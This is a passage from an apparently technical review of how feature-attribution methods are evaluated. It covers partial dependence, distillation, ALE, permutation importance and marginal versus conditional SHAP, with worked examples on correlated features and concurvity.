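Two more features, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$, are noise. All features are independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$. Tan and colleagues trained a large network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a small one with one hidden layer of 8 units, and an additive model made of trees.

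They explained both networks with partial dependence and with *distillation*, which trains an additive model to imitate the network. The additive model (the "student") never sees the labels. Its curves $h_i$ minimise the squared distance to the network's output $N$ on the training rows:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(N(x^{(k)}) - h_0 - \sum_i h_i\big(x_i^{(k)}\big)\Big)^2 .$$

The student's curves are the explanation. Partial dependence queries the network on altered rows, whereas distillation uses only its outputs on real ones.

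The table gives the root-mean-square error of each model and each explanation in predicting the labels:

| | Model itself | Distilled explanation | PDP explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model trained on the labels | 0.02 | – | – |
| Large network | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

These errors are measured against the known formula, so they do not measure faithfulness to the network. A perfect copy of the small network would score 0.46, and an explanation that scored 0.02 would not show the network's mistakes.

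The additive model in the first row serves as a control for the distilled explanations. Its curves match the formula almost perfectly, so this type of model can represent the true effects, and 50,000 samples are enough to learn them. The distilled explanations use the same type of model and the same training procedure, with the network's outputs in place of the labels. Their curves miss some of the more complicated parts of the formula, and those for the smaller network miss more. Since only the training targets changed, Tan and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks. The PDP curves have no such control, but they resemble the distilled curves for each network and differ between the two networks in the same way.

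It may seem odd that the distilled explanation of the large network predicts the labels better than the network does. The theorem on the best additive approximation explains why. If $N_{\text{add}}$ is the additive function closest to the network, the squared error splits in two, because $F_1$ is additive and its features are independent:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(N - F_1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(N_{\text{add}} - F_1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(N - N_{\text{add}})^2\big].$$

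For the large network, the published errors give $0.0196 = 0.0144 + 0.0052$. So roughly a quarter of its squared error comes from interactions that the formula does not contain and the additive explanation leaves out. The rest comes from wrong main effects, which a faithful explanation has to reproduce. For the small network, nearly all the error is in the main effects.

A network can predict well and still get individual effects badly wrong. The variance of $F_1$ is about 5.7, so even the small network explains about 96% of it. But the effects of $x_4$ and $x_6$, the two features that Tan and colleagues plot, have standard deviations of only 0.29 and 0.27. A network that ignored both features but fit everything else perfectly would have an error of 0.40, which is lower than the small network's. A benchmark that checked only for high accuracy could count errors in weak effects that the network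 never learned as the explainer's errors.

By training repeatedly, a tester can also measure how much each source contributes to the error. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) compare the PDP curves of fitted models with those of the true formula. They split the expected squared error into squared bias, variance from training a new model, and variance from the sample used to compute the curve. To estimate the last of these, they keep each trained model fixed and recompute its curve on 30 new samples.

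These tests used splines and boosted trees instead of neural networks, but the same method applies to neural networks. In one test, boosted trees overfitted 1,250 rows generated from a standard formula with an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. For PDP curves of $x_1$ computed on the training rows, the choice of rows accounted for about 3% of the variance and the model for the rest. By contrast, with accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up small changes in output within narrow intervals of a feature, the choice of rows accounted for 77% of the variance in curves of $x_4$ computed on only the 250 validation rows.

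### Main effects and total effects

Tan and colleagues then added three interactions:

$$F_2(x) = F_1(x) + x_1x_2 + |x_3|^{2|x_4|} + \sec(x_3x_5x_6).$$

They compare explanations with two reference curves. The *main effect* of a feature is its own term in the formula. The *total effect* also includes every interaction that involves the feature, averaged over the other features. For $x_4$, the main effect is $e^{-2x_4^2}$. The only interaction with $x_4$ is $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, and its average over $x_3$ is

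$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}|x_3|^{2|x_4|}\,dx_3 = \int_0^1 u^{2|x_4|}\,du = \frac{1}{2|x_4| + 1}.$$

The total effect is the sum of the two:

| $x_4$ | Main effect | Average of the interaction | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| ±0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| ±1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The main effect is a smooth hill, while the total effect has a sharp peak at 0. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the main and total effects are the same because $x_1x_2$ averages to zero over either feature.

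This distinction depends on how one writes the formula. The functional ANOVA convention assigns the part $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ to the main effect of $x_4$ because it depends on $x_4$ alone. What Tan and colleagues call the total effect is then the main effect after centring.

Tan and colleagues trained the large network on $F_2$ and explained it with PDP, with distillation, and with SHAP values averaged over all inputs that share a feature value. For $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, all three kinds of curve looked much more like the total effect than the main effect, and averaged SHAP came closest. The PDP curves were the smoothest. They attribute the rougher distilled curves to the tree-based students, and the rougher SHAP curves to averaging fewer points. None of the curves showed a visible trace of $x_1x_2$.

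The three methods differ in how they include an interaction in the effect of a single feature. PDP averages the interaction over $x_3$. Distillation adds to the curve for $x_4$ whatever part of the interaction improves its fit to the network. SHAP splits the interaction between the features separately at each input. If the network had learned $F_2$ exactly, the interaction's centred average at $x_4 = 1$ would be $-0.22$. Its share in the SHAP value of $x_4$ would be $-0.11$ when $x_3 = 1$ and $-0.25$ when $x_3 = 0.5$. Averaged over all values of $x_3$, this share is also $-0.22$.

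Tan and colleagues conclude that the methods allocate interactions slightly differently, that all the allocations are valid, and that nobody can quantify which is better. This is reasonable for the choice between main and total effects, which is a matter of convention, but less convincing for the three sets of curves. With independent features, the centred PDP curve, the averaged SHAP curve and the ideal distilled curve are the same function. The differences in this experiment must therefore come mostly from estimation error, from sources such as the jagged trees and small samples, and that error is measurable. When features are correlated, the three methods estimate different functions.

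### Networks with weights set by hand

Another way to avoid the blame problem is to skip training. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set every weight of a convolutional image classifier by hand. The network detects small pixel patterns and combines them by logical rules. For example, a unit with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 computes AND, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a bias of 0, and outputs capped at 1, it computes OR.

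Brandt and colleagues derive the true explanation by tracing credit from the output back to the pixels. An AND passes the full credit to each input, while an OR divides it among the active ones. At the pixels, they multiply the credit by the pattern detector's weights and, for patterns that support the class, by the pixel values. They score explanations from 0 to 1, taking signs into account. Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, scored 0.94. The gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.90, Kernel SHAP 0.44 and LIME 0.41.

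The network's computation is known exactly, but the division of credit still depends on rules that Brandt and colleagues chose. If both inputs of an AND are on, their rule gives each a credit of 1, whereas Shapley values with an all-off baseline would give each 1/2. Their rules also multiply weights by pixel values, which resembles multiplying gradients by inputs and so helps the gradient methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP marked over 90% of the relevant pixels, but only about 3% of the pixels they marked were relevant, and a different rule for AND would not fix that.

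In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each perform one simple kind of computation, then trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on the same tasks. For both kinds, they derived the true contributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over five trials. LIME here uses a linear fit without a penalty, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

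| Task | Network | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME | Network's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Trained | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Meaningful zeros | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Trained | 0.301 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 1.100 |
| Interactions | Hand-built | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| | Trained | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.032 |
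| Conflicting features | Hand-built | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 | 0.000 |
| | Trained | 0.574 | 0.068 | 0.253 | 0.160 |

In the task with meaningful zeros, the output depends on whether a feature is exactly 0, as when a heart rate of 0 indicates cardiac arrest. None of the three explainers made errors on the hand-built network, so their errors on the trained network probably reflect what that network failed to learn. These errors also varied a lot between trials. In the interaction task, a yes/no feature determines the weight of a continuous one. The errors in this task hardly changed with training, so the network did not cause most of them.

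Some of the 0.073 for Shapley sampling may come from a difference in definition rather than a mistake by the explainer. Setting one input to 0 removes its whole interaction, while Shapley values share the interaction. The gap between Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling is easier to interpret because both estimate Shapley values. It was largest for conflicting features, where one feature can cancel another's effect (0.470 for Kernel SHAP and 0.055 for Shapley sampling). Sampling error in Kernel SHAP is the most likely cause. Kernel SHAP was exact on the weighted sum, where the algebra rules out subset-sampling error.

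### Taking the truth from the trained network's output

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the blame problem by measuring how a trained network responds to a fixed change in its input. In their tabular test, three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6,$$

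and 0 otherwise. They trained a network with three layers of 128 units, which reached a precision and recall of 0.98. A feature's true importance is the drop in the network's output when that feature goes down by one step.

A similarity score measures how closely the explained importance matches the true importance, with 1 being perfect. The absolute gradient scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. No method did well on the other two data types, where the best scores were 0.38 on silhouettes of artificial birds and 0.52 on time series made from the birds' outlines.

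The gradient's near-perfect score on the table follows from the definition of the truth, since the change in output over a step of 0.01 is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01. Kernel SHAP and LIME answered a different question, because they replaced feature values with 0. Suppose the network's output depends only on the sum in the formula, and consider the input $(1, 0.4, 0.4)$:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
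|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sum, compared with all features at 0 | 69% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the change from one step down | 1% | 66% | 33% |

The sine curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, so a small change in $x_1$ barely changes the output there, even though $x_1$ contributes most of the sum. An explainer that reproduced the first row perfectly would have a similarity of about 0.32 with the second. The low scores of SHAP and LIME are therefore weak evidence that they misdescribe the network.

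### SHAP on features inside a language model

Nobody has a formula for a language model or its data, so Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP with the effects of changing the model's internal state. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of 32,768.

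Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, or *probes*, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The probes were a logistic regression with 76% accuracy and a small neural network with 74%. They computed SHAP values for the probes' outputs and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. They then raised each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

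For importance, which ignores signs, the rank correlation between the SHAP averages and the measured effects across 116 features was 0.26 with the logistic probe and 0.28 with the network probe. For direction, which includes signs, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The logistic probe's raw weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

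The direction result says little about SHAP, because averaging removes the sign that the test needs. For the logistic probe, the averaged SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ the feature's mean over the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean over 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same data set, so $\bar x_j - \mu_j$ is sampling noise and its sign is random. A correlation near zero is what one would expect even from perfect SHAP values. Raising a feature's activation tests a slope, and the slope of this probe is $w_j$. SHAP values for single sentences keep more information about direction. Among the features active in a sentence, their average correlation with the effects of switching features off was 0.14 for the logistic probe and 0.09 for the network probe.

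Any disagreement in the importance result is also hard to trace to one cause. SHAP explains the probe, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measure the effect on GPT-2, which may not use a feature in the way the probe does. They computed exact SHAP values for the logistic probe with the chosen background, so any disagreement with GPT-2 must come from the difference between the two models, the averaging, or the choice of intervention and output words. A known formula would let a tester separate these causes.

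Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested two kinds of edit with a known effect on sentiment, making 100 of each. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, single-sentence SHAP values separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the score was 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

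## Correlated features

Most real tables contain correlated features, such as a person's height and weight. If a model has main effects only, correlation does not affect partial dependence or marginal SHAP, because both average over each column separately and do not depend on how the columns are paired. Correlation can still make an explanation look wrong in three ways. Conditional SHAP shares credit between correlated features by definition. A model that is not additive may make odd predictions at feature combinations that never occur. Training may also split one real effect between two features, and even a perfect explainer will then show the split.

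### Conditional SHAP shares credit by definition

Suppose we want to explain the output of the model $F(x) = x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.8. Marginal and conditional SHAP differ here only in the expected output when $x_2$ is present and $x_1$ is absent. Marginal SHAP draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so the expected output is 0. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$, which makes high values of $x_1$ more likely, so the expected output is 0.8.

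| Features present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal SHAP, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so its value is 1 and the value of $x_2$ is 0. Under conditional SHAP, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to $x_2$, although the model does not use $x_2$.

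For a linear model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ with two standard normal features of correlation $\rho$, the same calculation gives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2x_2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1x_2 - \beta_2x_1).$$

The first part of each expression is the marginal SHAP value. The second part moves credit from one feature to the other, which cancels in the total but can make explanations look odd. At $(0, 1)$ the model $F = x_1$ returns its average output of 0, but conditional SHAP gives $-0.4$ to $x_1$ and $0.4$ to $x_2$. This is because knowing $x_2$ raises the expected output, and then learning $x_1$ brings it back down.

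For any model with main effects only, adding feature $i$ to the set $S$ changes the conditional expectation by

$$f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid x_S] + \sum_{j \notin S \cup \{i\}} \big(\mathbb{E}[f_j \mid x_S, x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid x_S]\big),$$

and the conditional SHAP value is the Shapley-weighted average of these changes over all sets $S$ without $i$. The first difference is the feature's own effect minus what the present features already led one to expect. The sum is what feature $i$ reveals about the features that are still absent. If all features are independent, the sum is 0 and the rest is $f_i(x_i) - \bar f_i$, the marginal SHAP value.

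Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, work this out for linear models with any number of normal features. The expected values of the absent features are then a linear function of the present ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_A \mid x_S] = \mu_A + B\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad B = \Sigma_{AS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1},$$

where $A$ is the set of absent features, $\mu$ stands for the means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix. One of their examples is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6, so the correlated pair moves towards an equal split.

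When features are correlated, the change from adding a feature depends on which features are already present. Kernel SHAP therefore no longer gets the exact answer on additive models from any sufficiently varied sample of feature sets. Chen and colleagues found that it had no sampling error with independent features but converged more slowly as the correlation rose.

The definition also affects how to interpret the tests on additive networks. Carmichael and Scheirer scored SHAPR against the model's own terms, so on correlated data such as Boston housing, SHAPR would have shown some error even if it had estimated the conditional distributions perfectly.

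### Queries where there are no data

To compute the partial dependence of height, the procedure gives every person in the data the same height, say 1.95 metres, including those who weigh 45 kilograms. A flexible model may predict almost anything for such a person, because its training data included no one similar.

The size of the problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both follow the same value, uniform between 0 and 1, with a little independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each. Their correlation is about 0.97. Let the true formula be $x_1 + x_2^2$, and let the trained model compute

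$$x_1 + x_2^2 + 5(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The extra term averages only 0.025 on the data, so it would hardly change measured accuracy. But partial dependence pairs each value of $x_1$ with the full range of $x_2$, where the term can reach 5. The true effect of $x_1$ rises steadily by 1 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, but the partial dependence curve falls by about 0.75 over the first half of the range and then rises by about 1.75.

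Strictly speaking, the curve is faithful, because it correctly averages the model's outputs at those inputs. But the model's outputs are wrong in a region without data, so anyone using the plot to learn about the process behind the data, or about how the model behaves on real people, will draw the wrong conclusion.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposes a curve that avoids most of these queries, called accumulated local effects (ALE). For feature $i$, the procedure is:

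1. Cut the feature's range into intervals that hold equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, query the model with feature $i$ at the interval's upper edge and again at its lower edge, leaving the row's other features alone, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing $z$, and centre the resulting curve.

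Before centring, the curve is

$$\mathrm{ALE}_i(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(z)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{r \in N_k} \Big[F\big(z_k, x^{(r)}_{-i}\big) - F\big(z_{k-1}, x^{(r)}_{-i}\big)\Big],$$

where $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ rows in interval $k$, whose edges are $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$, and $k(z)$ is the interval that contains $z$.

ALE moves each row only a short distance, so a tall person becomes slightly taller or shorter and their weight is still plausible for their height. In the example above, rows with $x_1$ near 0.2 also have $x_2$ near 0.2, where the term $5(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is almost flat. The ALE curve for $x_1$ is therefore close to the true straight line.

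Taking differences matters as much as staying near the data. Averaging the model's output over the rows with a given $x_1$ would give a curve close to $x_1 + x_1^2$, because $x_2$ rises with $x_1$ and the average includes the effect of $x_2$. Taking the difference between two queries on the same row cancels that effect. For the same reason, ALE recovers every effect of a model with main effects only, up to a constant and the width of the intervals. It also needs only two queries per row, whereas partial dependence needs one per row for every point on the curve.

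Apley tested both curves on data of this kind, with 200 rows and the formula $x_1 + x_2^2$. In one simulation, the labels had no noise and the model was a regression tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence of $x_1$ was much too high at small values of $x_1$ because it included predictions from the corner where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large. There was no data in that corner, and the tree overestimated the output there. The ALE curves closely followed the true line and the true parabola.

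Another simulation added noise to the labels and used a small neural network, retrained on 50 fresh data sets. These networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.965 to 0.975 compared with a theoretical limit of 0.972. Their ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of their partial dependence curves were so inaccurate that Apley considers them of little use. This result is more worrying than the one for the tree, because no one could have detected the problem from the networks' accuracy.

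When features interact, ALE and partial dependence also differ by definition. For $F = x_1x_2$, where the features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the partial dependence of $x_1$ is flat at 0. The local slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho z$ over the rows with $x_1 = z$, so the centred ALE curve is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)/2$. (Apley prints it without the factor of 1/2.) If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the two ALE curves add up to $x_1^2$, the model's output on the data, minus a constant. Apley considers it largely academic whether the parabola or the flat line is the better "main effect", because no main effect should be read alone when there is a strong interaction.

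ALE's drawback is that it shows almost nothing about the model's behaviour away from the data, where models are sometimes used. If a hospital uses a model on patients whose features combine differently from those in the training data, for example, a strange partial dependence curve would have been a useful warning. Dependence between features also largely determined which explainer scored best in the tests by Selbæk and Hammer.

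### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance, a popular score for a feature's overall importance, has the same weakness as partial dependence. It shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error increases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested it on a formula whose correct ranking is known:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

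Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear regressions on 2,000 rows. All features were uniform on $[0, 1]$ and independent, except that $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. For a linear model, a feature's expected importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of correlation between features, so $x_1$ to $x_5$ should have equal importance.

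When the features were independent, $x_1$ to $x_5$ tied in importance for all three kinds of model. With the correlation at 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regressions kept the correct order. All the models had the same data and the same importance measure, so the error must come from how forests and networks extrapolate. In a region of the feature space without data, a tree predicts an average taken from whichever part of the data its splits connect to that region. Networks were less biased there, but varied a lot from one training run to the next.

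More data helped only partly. In a variant where the true average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 4, counting from the least important, their estimated average rank stayed at 5 or higher under strong correlation, even with 5,000 rows.

Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing a feature's replacement values conditional on the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. Both methods avoid regions without data, but they measure something different, namely what a feature adds beyond the others. For a linear model, this shrinks the importance to the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict, which is about a fifth at a correlation of 0.9. The importance of $x_1$ then falls below that of $x_7$, even though the coefficient of $x_1$ is twice as large.

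*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the test and again finds that unrestricted shuffling misestimates the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Using replacement values that preserve the correlations gave estimates close to the ground truth for linear models and neural networks, with more scatter for forests.

### One real effect, two features

Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important in hourly bicycle-rental data when they shuffled it, but quite unimportant when they also retrained the model. This is probably because the data also include "feeling temperature", which the retrained model can use instead. Tan and colleagues used bicycle-rental data for a more controlled experiment on these two features, whose correlation is 0.988.

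They doubled the number of rentals in every row with a temperature between 15 and 18, without changing the feeling temperature. For comparison, they also raised the label by 1 in rows with humidity between 55 and 65. Humidity is only weakly correlated with the other features (at most 0.346). They then retrained a neural network with two hidden layers and computed an additive explanation of it. Changing the labels in the temperature rows added a bump to the curves for both temperature and feeling temperature, though ideally it would have changed only the temperature curve.

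Tan and colleagues conclude that one cannot analyse correlated features independently. However, their experiment does not show whether the split arose in the network or in the explanation. The network may have learned to use both temperatures, in which case the explanation is faithful to the network and only looks wrong about the data. But if the explanation was distilled, the additive student had the same two nearly interchangeable features and could have split an effect that the network assigns to temperature alone.

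Neural additive models remove this ambiguity, because their curves are the model. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, study what happens to those curves under *concurvity*, the counterpart of correlation for curves. Perfect concurvity means that there are curves $g_i$, not all zero, and a constant $c_0$ such that

$$c_0 + \sum_i g_i(x_i) = 0$$

on every row. Anyone can add these curves to a model without changing a single prediction on the data. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, for example, then $x_1$ and $4x_1 - 3x_2$ are the same model as far as the data can tell.

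Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models on data from the formula $y = 1 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2$, with 40 random starting points per setting. The models used only $x_1$ when the features were independent, but used both when the features were identical. In the identical case, a faithful explainer would therefore have shown an effect of $x_2$ that the formula does not contain.

A table of correlations can miss this problem. In another test, $x_1$ was normally distributed, $x_2$ was its absolute value, and the label was $x_2$. The two features are uncorrelated, but a model can turn $x_1$ into a second copy of $x_2$ by learning the absolute value. The model did roughly this, and the two learned curves had a correlation of 0.92.

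To remedy this, they add a training penalty equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of learned contributions. In the second test, this reduced the correlation to −0.03. When the features were identical, the penalised models chose between them at random. When the correlation was 0.9, they chose the correct feature, $x_1$, more often. The penalty can therefore help identify the correct feature only if the data distinguish it from the other.

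An experiment on Californian house prices compared 60 networks trained with the penalty to 60 trained without it. The unpenalised networks gave large effects to a district's population and number of households, and these effects mostly cancelled each other out. The penalty made both effects small. It also made the importance of most correlated features more consistent between runs, but for pairs such as latitude and longitude it tended to make the models use only one. The test error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. Cancelling curves contribute nothing to accuracy, so the penalty must have removed some real information as well. House prices depend on both latitude and longitude, so a model that drops one is easier to read but does not represent the market more accurately.

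### Which SHAP is right?

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that $v(S)$ should resemble the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. This supports conditional SHAP, because the conditional expectation is the best guess of that prediction in squared error. Marginal SHAP ignores what the known features reveal about the others, so it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that no real person has.

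Concurvity gives this position a further argument. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, with both standard normal, and explain three models that agree on every row, at the input $(1, 1)$:

| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $4x_1 - 3x_2$ | 4, −3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The random starting point may affect which of these models training produces, but not the conditional SHAP values, because conditional SHAP uses only the model's outputs on inputs that can occur.

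Marginal SHAP is also sensitive to hidden interactions. For the earlier formula $x_1 + x_2^2$, with features that increase together from 0 to 1, the correct centred effects at $(1, 1)$ are 0.50 and 0.67. If the trained model adds a term $x_1(x_1 - x_2)$, which has a typical size of 0.04 on the data, marginal SHAP would return about 0.83 and 0.33 instead.

The simulations that Aas and colleagues offer in support of their position cannot settle the dispute. In one, they fitted a linear regression to data from $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ plus noise, and ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than their conditional versions once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In another, with ten features and step-shaped effects, the average error fell from 1.182 for Kernel SHAP to 0.199 for their best version. Both tests took conditional Shapley values as the true values, so on the linear model Kernel SHAP was marked as wrong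 for returning the model's own centred effects. The simulations do show that the conditional values can be estimated fairly well, although the best estimator depended on the shape of the distribution.

Choosing between conditional and marginal SHAP can reverse an explanation in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to conditional SHAP and lowered it most according to marginal SHAP.

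Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's actual features from the values entered into the algorithm. A person's height and weight are linked, but the algorithm's inputs are separate causes of its output, and either can be set to any value. To find out what an input does, one should set it and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to the new value. The expected output under this intervention is the marginal expectation. On this view, the independence assumption in Kernel SHAP gives the right answer and needs no correction.

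Their example is $F = x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal. If both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each a value of 0.25, although changing the second input would never change the output. This objection seems decisive for a test of faithfulness, because an explainer that credits an input the model does not use has not described the model. However, accepting it means counting impossible inputs as legitimate evidence about the algorithm, even though the algorithm's behaviour on them may not interest anybody.

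Chen and colleagues argue that both versions are useful and that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. They illustrate each case with an experiment.

In the experiment for the model, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was inevitable, because setting feature $i$ of a linear model to its mean changes the output by exactly its marginal SHAP value. The experiment therefore illustrates well what marginal SHAP is for, but it is not independent evidence.

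Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. The Lasso had sometimes dropped a causal gene in favour of a correlated one, and conditional SHAP brought it back by spreading credit across correlated genes. Conditional SHAP was less faithful to the model but more useful, because it partly corrected the model's error. Chen and colleagues note that training an elastic net instead can give the same benefit. This type of regression spreads its weights over correlated genes, so marginal SHAP then reports weights that are already spread out.

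Conditional SHAP can also reveal when a model indirectly uses a feature that its designers deliberately left out, such as a protected characteristic. But Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis can do this too.

More recent papers mostly treat the two versions as measuring different things and try to give users more than one number. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value so that a single explanation covers both the model and the dependence between features. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, one could report 1 and 0 for the model and −0.4 and 0.4 for the dependence. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version for debugging and the conditional one for predictive importance. They also describe a compromise, a marginal version that fills in absent features only with combinations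 close to the data. This would address the complaint about impossible people, but it requires a model of which combinations are possible.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) takes a third position, that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal knowledge about the world. It measures how much a feature reveals about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. In general this requires a causal model of the features and the outcome, which the data alone do not provide.

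## Irrelevant features

Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model never uses, if a correlated feature matters. It is tempting to call such a feature irrelevant and the credit a mistake, but "irrelevant" has three meanings in this literature:

- An *unused* feature does not appear in the model's formula.
- A *suppressor* has no statistical association with the outcome, but the model uses it to predict better.
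- A *logically irrelevant* feature plays no part in settling the predicted class of one particular input, though it may matter for other inputs.

An explainer that is faithful to the model should give a contribution of 0 to any feature the model doesn't use. Researchers disagree about whether suppressors and logically irrelevant features should also get 0.

### Unused features

If the model does not use feature $i$, overwriting that feature never changes the output. Every point on its partial dependence curve is then an average of the same $n$ numbers, so the curve is flat at the model's average output $\bar F$. For marginal SHAP, $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S)$ are averages of the same outputs for every set $S$. Every difference in the Shapley formula is therefore 0, and so is $\phi_i$. Both results hold even if the model is not additive or the features are dependent.

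Kernel SHAP can give an unused feature a nonzero value if it samples few feature sets and the other features interact. Take $F = x_1x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.5)$, where the features are independent with mean 0, and add an unused $x_3$. Suppose Kernel SHAP samples only the sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$. Both have $v = 0$, so the regression sets $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0$. The three values must add up to 0.4, so the unused feature gets $\phi_3 = 0.4$. Adding the complements $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ gives the correct values 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Permutation SHAP cannot make this error, because adding an unused feature does not change $v$ in any order.

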